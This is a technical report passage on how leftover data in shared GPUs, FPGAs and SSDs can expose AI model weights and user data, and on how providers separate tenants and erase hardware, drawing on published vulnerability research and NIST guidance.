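| Imagination | Yes, according to Google | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA; tests agreed | No fix needed |
| Arm | No, according to Arm | No fix needed |
| Intel | No response; tests found no leak | None reported |

Arm's result is less clear than it appears in the table. Trail of Bits found nonzero values in the local memory of Arm's GPUs, but they were not the values its program had written there. Arm examined the results and concluded that they were not a leak.

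AMD's fix matters most for AI companies because it covers accelerators built for data centres. AMD describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. An administrator has to switch it on, and AMD expects it to slow down machines where several programs would otherwise run at once. A company that installs the new driver but keeps the default settings remains exposed. A company with a single trusted user per accelerator might reasonably accept that risk, but a provider that shares accelerators between customers should not.

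The fixes also took a long time. Trail of Bits reported the flaw in September 2023, and AMD acknowledged it within a week. The first fixes followed in May 2024, but the fix for leaks between virtual machines on the MI210 came only in June 2025. In July 2025, AMD was still aiming to release drivers for some older graphics cards that October.

Some AMD drivers for Linux had tried to clear local memory before the flaw became public. They ran the clearing as a separate kernel after the user's kernel, so another user's kernel could run in between and read the data. Trail of Bits concluded that the GPU has to treat a kernel and the clearing that follows it as a single step.

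### Values left in registers

Pustelnik and colleagues found that some GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm did not clear their registers before starting a new program. The paper is dated 16 January 2024, the same day as the LeftoverLocals announcement, and describes a similar threat, in which an attacker with no special privileges runs a program on the same GPU as the victim.

On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, the registers kept their old values. An Apple program can use up to 128 32-bit registers and a Qualcomm program up to 256, so each of the many parallel threads could leave behind at most 512 bytes on Apple or 1 KB on Qualcomm. On the NVIDIA GPUs, a later program could read only values that the earlier one had just written to memory, and apparently only some of those.

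A few hundred bytes per thread add up when thousands of threads repeatedly leave data behind. Pustelnik and colleagues recovered pixels from other programs and intermediate results from image-recognition models, and reconstructed the output of language models. They assumed that the attacker knew which model the victim was running and had a copy of it, though for some models partial knowledge was enough. Without such knowledge, the attacker could not tell which of the numbers recovered from many threads belonged together.

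NVIDIA's GPUs cleared local memory but left readable values in registers. Arm's GPUs were not affected by LeftoverLocals, but *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier flaw in Arm's Mali GPUs that gave new programs access to memory from programs that had ended. A vendor's statement that its chips are "not affected" therefore applies only to the flaw in question, and a provider that wants to rule out leftover data has to check each kind of memory separately.

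### Data that outlasts its refresh

Zhang and colleagues also tested field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange for a particular task. They used AMD's Alveo U280, a data-centre card with an FPGA and 32 GB of its own DRAM. The cards were in the Open Cloud Testbed, a public research cloud that gives each machine to one user at a time.

DRAM, the usual type of main and off-chip memory, stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a memory controller has to refresh it constantly. On this card, the controller is part of the circuit that the customer loads. When the customer logs out, the system wipes that circuit, which stops the refreshing. The data should then fade, although the system never deliberately clears it.

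The researchers wrote 4 GB of data to the memory, logged out, and logged in again as soon as the system allowed. Preparing the machine for a new user took about 17 minutes, after which 86% of the bits were still correct. A test photograph had turned purplish and was somewhat distorted, but it was easy to recognise.

This case is similar to cold-boot recovery because the data survives a period without refresh. It still counts as residue because the next user needs only a login to read the memory.

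Weights would survive less well than a photograph. If each bit has an independent 86% chance of surviving, the chance that a whole number survives is

- 0.86³² ≈ 0.8% for a 32-bit weight
- 0.86¹⁶ ≈ 9% for a 16-bit weight
- 0.86⁴ ≈ 55% for a 4-bit weight.

The estimates fit the measurements. Fewer than 1% of the 32-bit values in the test were intact, while about 58% of the 4-bit groups survived, based on the published counts. A 16-bit model with 90% of its weights damaged would almost certainly be useless, because a single wrong bit can make a weight thousands of times too large. A 4-bit quantized model would keep more than half of its weights intact, but it probably wouldn't work either.

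The damage is also partly predictable, because the same cells tended to fail each time. About 95% of the addresses that kept their contents in one trial also kept them in the next. Someone who had studied a particular card beforehand would know which bits were likely to be intact.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem would be worse if several customers shared an FPGA at the same time. The controller would have to keep running for the remaining customers, so a departed customer's memory would stay refreshed and fully readable. They note that Amazon's FPGA service explicitly clears this memory between users, while the standard software for these cards leaves clearing it to the user. A provider can therefore fix the leak by changing how it sets up its service, without changing the hardware.

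### Complete models from memory images

Researchers have recovered complete models from memory, but not from leftover data. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident or attack. In one example, a self-driving car has misread a traffic sign. The car's model has kept learning since it left the factory, so the manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches it.

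The tool works from a snapshot of the computer's main memory and another of the GPU's memory. It recovered all 30 models in the tests with perfect accuracy and loaded them into a new program, where they behaved exactly like the originals. The largest had about 94 million parameters, or 376 MB at four bytes each. Recovering and restarting a model took up to about six hours.

The investigator in this scenario has full access to the machine and takes the snapshots while the model is still loaded. The next tenant of a rented accelerator would find only what the last program had left, and would not have the main memory. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, the GPU stores the weights of all layers one after another without marking where each table begins or ends, so the tool first has to read that information from the main memory.

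The missing information would matter less if the attacker already knew the model's architecture. Many developers build on published models, whose tables have known names and sizes. Even an encrypted file in the CryptoTensors format would help the attacker interpret the contents of the GPU's memory, because the file's header is readable.

### How much of a model could leak

The kind of memory limits what an attacker could find in it, and researchers have mostly not tried to recover everything that could be there.

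| Where the data was | Who read it | What they recovered | What else it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip GPU memory | The next program or virtual machine | Test strings, pictures, text | Weights, training batches, the KV cache |
| Local memory on the chip | A program sharing the GPU | A chatbot's answers and fragments of weights | Fragments of training batches |
| Registers | A program sharing the GPU | Pixels, intermediate results, a model's output | Individual weights |
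| DRAM attached to an FPGA | The next user | A damaged photograph | Damaged weights or training data |
| Main and GPU memory together | An investigator with full access | Complete small models | Larger models, if the method scales |

No published experiment appears to have recovered a complete weight file that a previous tenant left in memory. For off-chip memory, this is mainly because nobody seems to have tried it with a modern model. The hospital's 16 GB model fits on one 80 GB accelerator. If the provider failed to clear that accelerator, the next tenant could in principle copy all 16 GB, but would then have to identify each table and would lose any part that another program had overwritten.

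A training run would leave different data in the same memory. When a developer trains a model on medical scans, the accelerator holds a batch of them at a time, much as the cards in the 2016 tests held photographs. The training program usually converts the scans into another number format first, so Zhou and colleagues' methods would need some adjustment. A batch might contain only a few dozen scans out of many thousands, but a leak would be serious for those patients.

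A leading laboratory's model is harder to recover in this way because its weights are spread over many accelerators, and an outsider would have to be the next user of all of them before anything overwrote the weights. RAND's SL3 also forbids using machines that hold weights to serve other organisations, so if a laboratory follows this rule, no other organisation uses the hardware until the laboratory gives it up.

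The published experiments leave open whether repeated leaks from on-chip memory could expose a whole model. If each pass through the 7-billion-parameter model left a different 80 MB of weights, 55 passes could cover the whole file. But local memory holds only what each compute unit loaded last, and a GPU that repeats the same calculation may leave the same fragments every time. In that case, a listener would never recover more than 2% of the file. Trail of Bits did not need to test this because its demonstration used a public model.

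The tests also cover little of the hardware that leading developers now use. The experiments with NVIDIA's off-chip memory used cards from the early 2010s. LeftoverLocals used a desktop card, although AMD's bulletin confirms that the flaw also affected AMD's data-centre accelerators. None of these studies examined Google's TPUs or other specialised AI chips.

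## How shared accelerators are separated and cleared

A provider that rents out accelerators has to keep customers separate from one another, whether they use a chip at the same time or one after another. NIST's SC-4, the control on shared resources, leaves the method to the provider. In practice, the method depends mostly on how much of the chip each customer gets.

### Ways to share an accelerator

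In the simplest arrangement, several programs share one GPU under one operating system. They normally take turns (time-slicing). NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead lets them run at the same time, so that small programs don't leave most of the chip idle. Either way, the programs share one pool of off-chip memory, and each program's part returns to the pool when the program ends. Trail of Bits saw the LeftoverLocals leak between programs sharing a GPU under one operating system.

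NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a chip into instances, each with its own memory, cache and computing units, according to BrainAI Pro's *NVIDIA vGPU 19.0 Enables Graphics and AI Virtualization on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2025), a repost of a product announcement. Tenants in different instances therefore don't use the same memory at the same time, but each new tenant of an instance gets the memory the last one used. The separation may also be imperfect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, cites a 2023 study that challenged MIG's isolation by working out how the GPU's caches for translating memory addresses behave. A leak through those caches would be a side channel, so clearing memory wouldn't stop it.

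A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that looks like a separate card to a virtual machine. The operator's host software keeps control of the physical card and lets the virtual machines take turns on it, or on one MIG instance. BrainAI Pro gives a maximum of 48 virtual machines on one Blackwell card with 96 GB of memory. Each would then have 2 GB, so the hospital's 16 GB model would need a much larger share.

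A tenant can also have a whole GPU. In passthrough, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) connects the GPU directly to one virtual machine. Under NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, its software for the fast links between GPUs, the hypervisor resets the GPU before the virtual machine starts and again after it shuts down. In the largest arrangement, the tenant rents the entire server. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how NICo, the company's software for operators of such servers, prepares a server for the next tenant.

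| Arrangement | Memory in common | Who clears it, and when | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several programs under one operating system | One pool, in separate allocations | The driver or the application, with no general guarantee; in confidential mode, the driver orders clearing when a program frees memory | Gu and colleagues, for confidential mode only |
| MIG | None at the same time | Up to the operator's software, when an instance changes hands | BrainAI Pro, for the separation only |
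| Virtual GPU | One card's memory, in separate shares | Up to the operator's host software; the shutdown steps include no reset | NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide |
| Whole GPU | None at the same time | The hypervisor resets the GPU before the virtual machine starts and after it stops | NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide |
| Whole server | None at the same time | The operator's cleanup software, after the tenant leaves | NVIDIA's cleanup workflow |

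Virtual GPUs are not reset because resetting a card would interrupt every other tenant on it. The host software instead has to clear one tenant's share while the rest of the card keeps working. A customer who rents a virtual GPU or a MIG instance should ask the provider whether its software does this.

A reset doesn't always clear memory, as Maurice and colleagues found on an older card. It does on an H100 in confidential mode, but a provider that promises only a "reset" hasn't said whether the data will be erased.

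Operators can sometimes skip the reset. Some systems connect GPUs across many servers, and the operator divides these GPUs into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, a GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and each link between GPUs belongs to only one tenant. In January, NVIDIA (2026) introduced two modes for moving a GPU between partitions. The default mode, intended for systems with several tenants, requires a reset. The "trusted" mode skips the reset, so the GPU can start work in its new partition immediately. This saves time for a company that moves GPUs between its own teams, but a provider that used it for unrelated customers would lose a chance to clear the GPU.

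### From tenant A to tenant B

Suppose the hospital's developer, tenant A, has run the medical model on a virtual machine with its own H100. The developer ends the rental, and tenant B gets the GPU next.

1. A's programs end, and the driver marks their memory as free. A can verify this from inside the virtual machine.
2. The driver releases its state, such as its records of which program used which memory. In confidential mode, it also destroys the keys that it shares with the GPU. A can verify that the driver has shut down, because it runs in A's virtual machine.
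3. The operator's hypervisor resets the GPU. Neither tenant can verify this, because A no longer has access and B doesn't have it yet.
4. The GPU's memory is overwritten, as part of the reset or in a separate step. A can't verify this. B could look for leftover data on arrival, but that wouldn't help A.
5. The operator checks the firmware, the built-in software of the GPU and the server. B can't verify this in ordinary mode. In confidential mode, B can check the GPU's firmware through attestation.
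6. The hypervisor connects the GPU to B's virtual machine and sets up its links to other GPUs. B can see which GPU it has, but not how the operator has configured the switches between GPUs.

The most important steps in clearing a shared accelerator happen after the tenant whose data is at risk has left. The next tenant is better placed to notice a failure, but an honest customer has little reason to search for a stranger's data, and a dishonest one who finds it has no reason to report it.

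Operators have better tools for the last step than tenants do. NVIDIA supplies a program that reads the switches' routing tables and shows which GPUs can reach each other. It recommends running the program regularly as virtual machines start and stop, but the program doesn't support systems with the newer B200 GPUs.

When A has rented the whole server, the operator has more to check, because A may have changed the firmware or network settings. NICo restarts the server into its own cleaning software and disconnects it from A's network. It then erases the drives, checks the inventory and returns the server to the pool only after the required checks succeed. NVIDIA lists five results that the cleaning software can report: two for drives, two for the server's main memory and one for the network between servers. None covers GPU memory. Restarting the server during cleanup may clear the GPUs, but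 the operator gets no separate confirmation that it did.

The "memory overwrite" check passes if a particular firmware setting is set to 1. This setting requests that the firmware overwrite main memory at the next restart, so a pass shows that the overwrite was requested, but not that it happened. An operator with stricter rules can cut all power to the server and wait. NICo's firmware measurements are also optional, and the operator can run them in a permissive mode.

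### What cloud providers disclose

NVIDIA includes "tenant sanitization between allocations" in the software it offers cloud companies, but each company decides whether to use that software and how strictly to configure it, so NVIDIA's documents don't show what any particular provider does.

Researchers have reported only limited information from the providers themselves. The accounts of Amazon's FPGAs and early GPU machines don't describe how the hardware is cleared, and the GPU account dates from 2014, too old to be evidence about today's service.

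Clearing is harder to check independently on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips than on NVIDIA's GPUs. Many companies operate NVIDIA's GPUs, and outside researchers can buy one and test it, as Gu and colleagues did. Google and Amazon design their chips and also run most of them, so a customer who rents one depends on the same company to design the clearing, carry it out and report how well it works. Before putting patient notes on such a chip, the hospital should ask the provider in writing which memories it clears, when it clears them, and what happens if clearing fails.

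### The firewall around GPU memory

With confidential computing, the GPU itself enforces some of the separation. NVIDIA's version grew out of a feature that protects films from copying by keeping decoded frames in an area of GPU memory that only the display hardware can read and pass on. An early trial on the Ampere generation protected data but not code. The H100, from the Hopper generation that followed, was NVIDIA's first GPU with full confidential computing.

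In confidential mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% as an example. A firewall stops the server's processor and other GPUs from reading this region. Once a computing unit on the GPU has used protected memory, the GPU also stops that unit from accessing anything outside it, so a faulty program can't simply copy weights to where the operator could read them.

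The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which the server's administrators could otherwise read and change. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole address range for these registers on an H100 in ordinary and confidential modes, with about 4.2 million reads in each. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't judge whether those still visible are harmless.

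### How weights reach the GPU

The processor and the GPU communicate over a connection called PCIe, which the operator could tap. Weights therefore cross it in encrypted form:

1. The driver in tenant A's protected virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU and derives separate keys from it for different tasks and directions. On an H100, there are 44.
2. The virtual machine encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and puts it in a staging buffer, a part of main memory that the operator can read.
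3. The GPU fetches the encrypted piece, checks its tag and decrypts it into the protected region.

Results return the same way. Each channel has counters that supply the GCM nonces, so an operator who replays an old message causes an error.

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the processor and the GPU and reported their findings to NVIDIA. The contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but much of the information about those commands wasn't. An attacker who controlled the server could see which commands were in progress and might be able to repeat or skip some of them. How long certain transfers took also partly revealed their size.

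These leaks reveal what the GPU is doing, not the weights. But the researchers couldn't assess the path that carries weights and datasets, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant software closed. They described how that path should work if it follows the same design, and marked its security as unknown. The tests are therefore good evidence about the driver's commands but weak evidence about the transfer of weights.

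### Scrubbing and the next tenant

Scrubbing means overwriting memory to erase the old values. In confidential mode, it happens at two points, the first while the tenant is still using the GPU. When a program frees memory, the driver writes a list of commands to overwrite it, signs the list and sends it to a security processor on the GPU. That processor checks the signature before carrying out the commands, so the operator can't quietly replace them with ones that leave the data in place.

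Gu and colleagues found that the last part of this exchange, the signal that scrubbing has finished, is unprotected. An attacker who controls the server could alter the signal, which could in principle make the driver treat memory as clean too early. The researchers didn't demonstrate a leak of weights this way, and the firewall would still keep the operator out of the protected region.

According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU must clear all its memory before reuse, because an attacker could move the GPU from one virtual machine to another while it still held data or keys. Their later paper describes a reset that deletes the keys and wipes the memory before anything outside the GPU can access it. This description comes from NVIDIA's patents rather than an independent test, so it shows how NVIDIA designed the reset but not whether the memory is empty afterwards.

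Attestation can't confirm that the memory is empty either. The H100's report has 64 records, which cover firmware and settings. Including the contents of 80 GB of memory would be impractical because nobody could know the correct values in advance. But attestation lets tenant A confirm, before loading any patient data, that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. A then knows that the clearing mechanism is in place, although it will run after A has left.

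### Which generations encrypt the off-chip memory

The H100 doesn't encrypt its off-chip memory, so the weights are readable there and only the firewall keeps others out. Gu and colleagues contrast this with confidential computing on ordinary processors, which encrypts main memory too. The H100's memory chips are in the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker can't clip a device onto the wires between them.

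In the newer Blackwell generation, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts data on its way to and from external memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). This card's memory chips are outside the processor's package, so the wires connecting them are easier to reach. The notes don't mention memory encryption for the B200, whose memory is inside the package.

Encrypting GPU memory also helps when a GPU passes from one tenant to the next. If the GPU discards the old key during a reset, the previous tenant's data becomes unreadable even if some of it was never overwritten. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, so clearing has to overwrite all of the previous tenant's data.

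### Several tenants on one confidential GPU

NVIDIA once presented confidential computing for several tenants on one GPU as a planned use. A user on NVIDIA's forum asked about it in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, after noticing that a newer white paper no longer included the example. Another user thought the hardware might support it through MIG but hadn't tried it, and nobody in the thread gave a working configuration.

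NVIDIA's documented confidential computing products assign whole GPUs. The August 2025 release supported several protected virtual machines on one server, each with one GPU. NVIDIA listed MPS as unsupported in confidential mode and didn't mention MIG. Its *Release Notes* for confidential containers also list whole-GPU passthrough for the H100 and H200. A customer should therefore assume that confidential computing on these GPUs means paying for a whole one.

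A model that needs several GPUs can run in Protected PCIe mode, which puts eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them in one virtual machine. At 80 GB each, the GPUs have 640 GB in total. The trillion-parameter model would not fit at two bytes per weight, but its 0.5 TB four-bit copy would, with some room for the KV cache. NVIDIA left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. The data stays within one tenant's virtual machine, so the lack of encryption matters mainly if somebody can tap the connections inside the server.

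This mode also can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. If the nonces for a key run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is safer than reusing a nonce. NVIDIA tells users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

### What confidential computing costs

Confidential computing barely slows the GPU's calculations, because the GPU works on decrypted data in its own memory. It mainly slows data transfers between the processor and the GPU. On early H100 systems, the processor's encryption speed limited these transfers to about 4 GB per second, while the connection can carry roughly 60.

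At 4 GB per second, the hospital's 16 GB model takes four seconds to reach the GPU instead of about a quarter of a second. This delay is negligible if a server loads the model once a day, but a server that switches between models every minute spends about 7% of its time loading them. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* also reports slower loading.

Programs that move data constantly can lose much more speed. Researchers made some programs run 2.2 times as fast on average in confidential mode by reducing the overhead, so the standard software must have been slowing those programs to about half the speed they could reach. A single overhead figure is therefore of little use to developers, who should measure the overhead with the model, typical request length and number of users that their service will have.

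Confidential mode has some drawbacks that don't appear in speed tests. In the August 2025 release, network cards couldn't read GPU memory directly in this mode, so data for another server had to take a longer route through the CPU. This is a serious problem for training across hundreds of servers, though it matters little for a model on one GPU. The GPU also turns off performance counters to prevent side channels, so engineers can't use them to find out why a program is slow.

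### The limits of commercial protection

NVIDIA's threat model, its list of the attacks the product should withstand, covers an attacker who can control the server's operating system, record traffic on the PCIe connection, install different firmware and move the GPU between virtual machines. It excludes attackers who open the GPU's package and probe the memory inside.

The exclusion is easy to defend for the GPU alone. Gu and colleagues point out that the package is dense and has many layers, so trying to open it will probably destroy the chip. An operator would also have to open it while the tenant's model was running.

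The server's main processor is a weaker point. The tenant's protected virtual machine holds the weights before they go to the GPU, and it has the keys for the transfer. Anyone who breaks into it can read the data, however well the GPU is protected. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works that attack or review the security of the AMD and Intel protections these virtual machines rely on. One of them, *BadRAM* (2025), concerns memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. If a processor guards only one of the addresses, an attacker may reach protected data through the other.

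Chip makers can fix many such flaws with new firmware, and attestation lets a tenant refuse machines that haven't installed it. But a fault in how memory is wired or encrypted may not be fixed until the next generation of chips. Guards and locked cabinets can protect servers from tampering, but not when the attacker is the operator, who employs the guards and has the keys.

How much this matters depends on which attackers the tenant expects. Confidential computing helps against an intruder on the host or a curious administrator working remotely, who are the people more likely to try to read a hospital's model. A laboratory that expects a state to pressure the operator or place staff in the operator's data centre can't rely on it alone.

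### Reuse inside one serving program

None of these measures separates customers who use the same program. When a company offers a chatbot to the public, thousands of people send requests to one model on one GPU. The company is the hardware's only tenant, so the GPU is not reset when one person's conversation ends and another's begins.

The memory at issue is mostly the KV cache. Programs such as vLLM divide it into small blocks and give a conversation more of them as it grows. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the cache takes 128 KiB per token, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up about 0.5 GB. When the conversation ends, the program can mark its blocks as free and assign them to another user's conversation without erasing them.

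The old values are usually harmless because the program overwrites them as the new conversation grows and reads only the positions it has filled. Separation therefore depends on the program correctly tracking which positions it has filled and which conversation is using each block. If a bug made it read past the end of the new data, the model would process part of the previous conversation. If a bug assigned one block to two people at once, each could influence the other's answers or receive parts of them.

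Clearing the blocks would prevent the first kind of leak and add little delay. An H100 can write about 3 TB per second to its memory, so clearing 0.5 GB takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. Clearing wouldn't prevent the second kind, because both people are still using the block. Confidential computing doesn't prevent either kind, because the program is allowed to read all of its own memory.

Some programs also share blocks on purpose. If two requests begin with the same long text, the program can compute the results for that text once and use them for both. The second answer then starts sooner, so someone timing the responses could guess whether somebody else had recently sent the same text. The company can avoid this by sharing results only between requests from the same customer.

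Adapters need the same care. If one base model serves several customers' adapters and the server picks the wrong one, it would answer another customer's question with the model trained on the hospital's notes. For data this sensitive, running a separate copy of the serving program for each customer, on its own GPU or MIG instance, is safer because a bookkeeping error can't expose one customer's adapter to another.

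### Dedicated or shared hardware

Sharing is attractive because many models are idle most of the time. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and the hospital's model is busy 10% of the time. Each busy hour costs $30 on a dedicated GPU but $6 if five tenants split the cost equally, which saves the hospital about $21,000 a year. That saving is large for a small clinic, but small compared with the harm from exposing thousands of patients' notes.

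Handing over whole GPUs also takes time. If a full cleanup takes 20 minutes, a GPU rented out in one-hour blocks spends a quarter of its time being cleaned. With 30-day rentals, the share falls to about 0.05%. Short rentals therefore give providers the strongest reason to shorten the cleanup and create the most handovers at which it can go wrong.

Tenants who share a GPU at the same time still face side channels, flaws in the separation and leftover data. A tenant with a whole GPU faces mainly leftover data, and only when it gives up the GPU. A company that owns its hardware can postpone dealing with leftover data until it sells or scraps the equipment, but it still has to separate its own teams and customers.

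For the patient notes, renting a whole GPU in confidential mode for a long period is a reasonable choice, since the model fits on one GPU and rarely needs reloading. A leading laboratory's unreleased weights need dedicated machines anyway under RAND's SL3. A model with published weights can share a GPU more freely, but only if its users' questions aren't sensitive, because the KV cache contains their data. A developer with several small models can run them in separate MIG instances on one dedicated GPU, which uses much of the time the GPU would otherwise sit idle without sharing it with another tenant.

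## What stays on drives and in cloud storage, and how it is erased

A tenant who returns a rented server returns its drives along with its accelerators, and drives keep their contents when the power goes off. Deleting a weight file beforehand helps very little because the system usually just marks the space as free, as it does with released memory. On modern drives, even overwriting the file can leave the old version in place.

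### Why flash keeps old data

AI servers usually keep local files on solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory chips. A flash chip holds data in pages of a few kilobytes, and typically 64 to 256 pages make up a block. The drive can write one page at a time, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s. To turn 0s back into 1s, it has to erase the whole block.

Changing one page in place would therefore mean copying and rewriting up to 255 others. The drive's controller instead writes the new version to an empty page, then updates a map that links each address the server uses to a physical page. When the server reads the same address, it gets the new version, but the old page keeps the old data until the controller erases its block.

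Three features of SSDs add to what stays behind:

- Spare capacity: a drive contains more flash than it advertises, and the server has no address for the extra part.
- Wear levelling: flash wears out after a limited number of erasures, so the controller spreads the writes evenly. If a program overwrites one address ten times, the data may go to ten different pages.
- Remapped blocks: when a block becomes unreliable, the controller retires it and uses another. The retired block may still contain readable data.

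*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) measured leftover data on solid-state drives. The drives in the study had between 6% and 25% more flash than advertised. The researchers wrote 1,000 small files to one drive, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some files.

Old copies of data in a drive's spare area are mainly a danger when the drive is stolen, sold or sent away for repair. Someone who has the drive itself can bypass its controller and read the chips directly. Wei and colleagues built equipment to do this for $1,000 and estimated that a simpler version would cost $200. The next tenant normally uses the drive through its controller, which returns only the current page for each address. This tenant can't read old pages in the spare area, but may be able to read a deleted file that nobody has overwritten.

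### The 2011 experiments

To test methods of erasing SSDs, Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable pattern, applied a method, dismantled the drives and searched the chips for the pattern. They collected 12 drives and also tested some separate flash chips.

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | 7 drives that supported it and didn't encrypt | 4 erased reliably, 2 only if their firmware had recently restarted, and 1 erased nothing |
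| Overwriting the whole drive | 8 drives | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of the data after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file | SSDs and USB drives, with 13 published methods | No method worked every time |
| Overwriting all free space 100 times | 1 SSD | 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained |
| Degaussing (applying a strong magnetic field) | 7 flash chips | All data remained |

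The drive that erased nothing reported that the erase had succeeded. Its file system still worked, so anyone could have plugged it in and opened the files. The two drives with the restart problem did report that the command had failed.

Wei and colleagues summarise their single-file results as between 4% and 75% of the file remaining on the SSD, but their detailed results go as low as 0.01% for some methods in some runs. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers tested several methods on the same drive and a later test could overwrite what an earlier one had left.

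The harm from recovering a given percentage of a file depends on what the file contains. Someone who recovered 4% of a model's weights could hardly run the model. But 4% of the hospital's 10,000 patient notes is 400 notes, each complete enough to harm a patient, and even 0.01% is one note. An encryption key is the worst case, since its 32 bytes fit in a single page and may decrypt everything else.

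The researchers also tried to make single-file erasure work by having the controller turn the remaining 1s in an old page into 0s, which destroys the data there without erasing the whole block. This caused no errors in chips that store one bit per cell. In chips that store two, it always damaged one other page, which the controller would have to copy first, and most of these chips developed further errors after repeated use. Because the denser chips tolerated it less, the method was unpromising for the larger drives that followed.

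### What has changed since

All these drives are now about 15 years old, so the results show how erasing can fail, but not how often it fails on the drives in a current AI server.

The standards have improved most. In 2011, only a draft standard included the command for erasing every block that contains user data, including blocks the server can't address, and none of the 12 drives supported it. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2883, a standard for erasing storage. Suhler (2024) explains in *Storage Sanitization* that a thorough erase under this standard has to cover all user data in the device, including its caches. The drive also can't be read or written until the erase succeeds, so a half-erased drive shouldn't go back into service unnoticed.

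Checking that a drive has been erased has also become easier. Drives store extra data with each page to correct errors, and erasing can make that data invalid. Ordinary reads then fail, so they can't show whether the old contents are gone. Suhler describes an addition to NVMe, the usual standard for connecting fast SSDs, that lets an erased drive return what is in its flash despite the errors. The drive may return different values each time someone reads the same place, because manufacturers don't want to reveal how reliable their flash is.

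This helps only if the drive's own firmware reports accurately. In 2024, the IEEE group was considering a certification programme for drives. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) still lists what counts as proof of erasure as an open question.

Erasing a single file on a drive that stays in use remains difficult, because the dedicated erase commands usually apply to the whole device. Operating systems can send an SSD a command called TRIM, which lists the addresses no longer in use. TRIM helps the controller manage free space, but in 2011 it had no reliable effect on security.

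### Stray copies of a model

Before developers can erase a model from a server, they have to know where it is. AI software and the operating system both write copies that nobody asked for:

| Copy | How it gets onto the drive |
|---|---|
| Model cache | Software that downloads a model keeps a copy in its own folder, often in the user's home directory, to avoid downloading it again |
| Temporary shards | Programs that quantize a model or merge it with an adapter write the result in pieces, and a crash can leave the pieces behind |
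| Old checkpoints | Training software deletes old checkpoints to save space, but the flash may keep their contents |
| Swap | When main memory runs short, the operating system moves some of its contents to the drive, which may include weights or keys |
| Crash dumps | When a program fails, the system may save the program's memory to a file so that engineers can find the fault |
| Container layers | A container image is a stack of layers. Deleting a weight file in a later layer hides it, but the earlier layer still contains it |
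| Saved KV cache | Some serving programs move the cache of idle conversations from memory to flash, which puts the users' data on the drive |

Some of these copies leave the server. An engineer may send a crash dump to a software vendor, or upload a container image to a registry where the rest of the company can download it. A crash dump from the program that loads the hospital's 16 GB model could contain every weight in readable form.

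Most of these files are outside the folder where the developer meant to keep the model. If the developer encrypts only that folder, the copies elsewhere stay readable. *Self-encrypting deception*, a 2019 study of encrypted drives by Meijer and van Gastel, gives this as the reason many users prefer to encrypt the whole drive, which also covers temporary files, swap and caches. Whole-drive encryption doesn't protect a copy that leaves the server or reduce the number of copies. A developer can reduce that number by turning off swap and crash dumps on machines that hold unreleased weights, and by loading the weights when a container starts instead of building them into its image.

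### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's SP 800-88 is the guideline that NSA recommends for choosing how to erase drives that held AI data. NIST published its second revision in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define three methods in the public draft from that July, and the final version keeps all three:

- Clear protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal interface. It usually means overwriting every address that the user can reach, or resetting the device if overwriting isn't possible.
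- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the drive usable. Its techniques include built-in commands that overwrite the medium, erase every block or destroy the encryption key.
- Destroy also makes laboratory recovery infeasible, and the drive can't store data afterwards. People can melt, burn or disintegrate it, for example.

The difference between clear and purge matters most for flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can address 900 GB. Clearing it overwrites the 900 GB and may leave old data in the other 124 GB, which is enough space for seven copies of the hospital's model.

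The revision also advises against overwriting hard drives many times with different patterns, which organisations used to do, sometimes in more than 30 passes. Chandramouli and Hibbard argue that this adds very little protection and that anyone who wants more than a clear should purge or destroy the drive. They also warn against relying on degaussing for flash, which is consistent with the 2011 tests. They advise against shredding for anything except the least sensitive data, because modern drives are so dense that even a small fragment can hold a lot of data. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it leaves parts that a laboratory could still read.

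The erasure method depends on how sensitive the data is, whether anyone will reuse the drive, and whether the drive will leave the organisation's control.

Chandramouli and Hibbard want organisations to judge a drive's sensitivity by its label and assume that it contains data as confidential as the system's rating. The high-water mark therefore applies to every drive in a server, even one that the developer believes held only a public web crawl. After a successful erase, the organisation can remove the old label from the drive.

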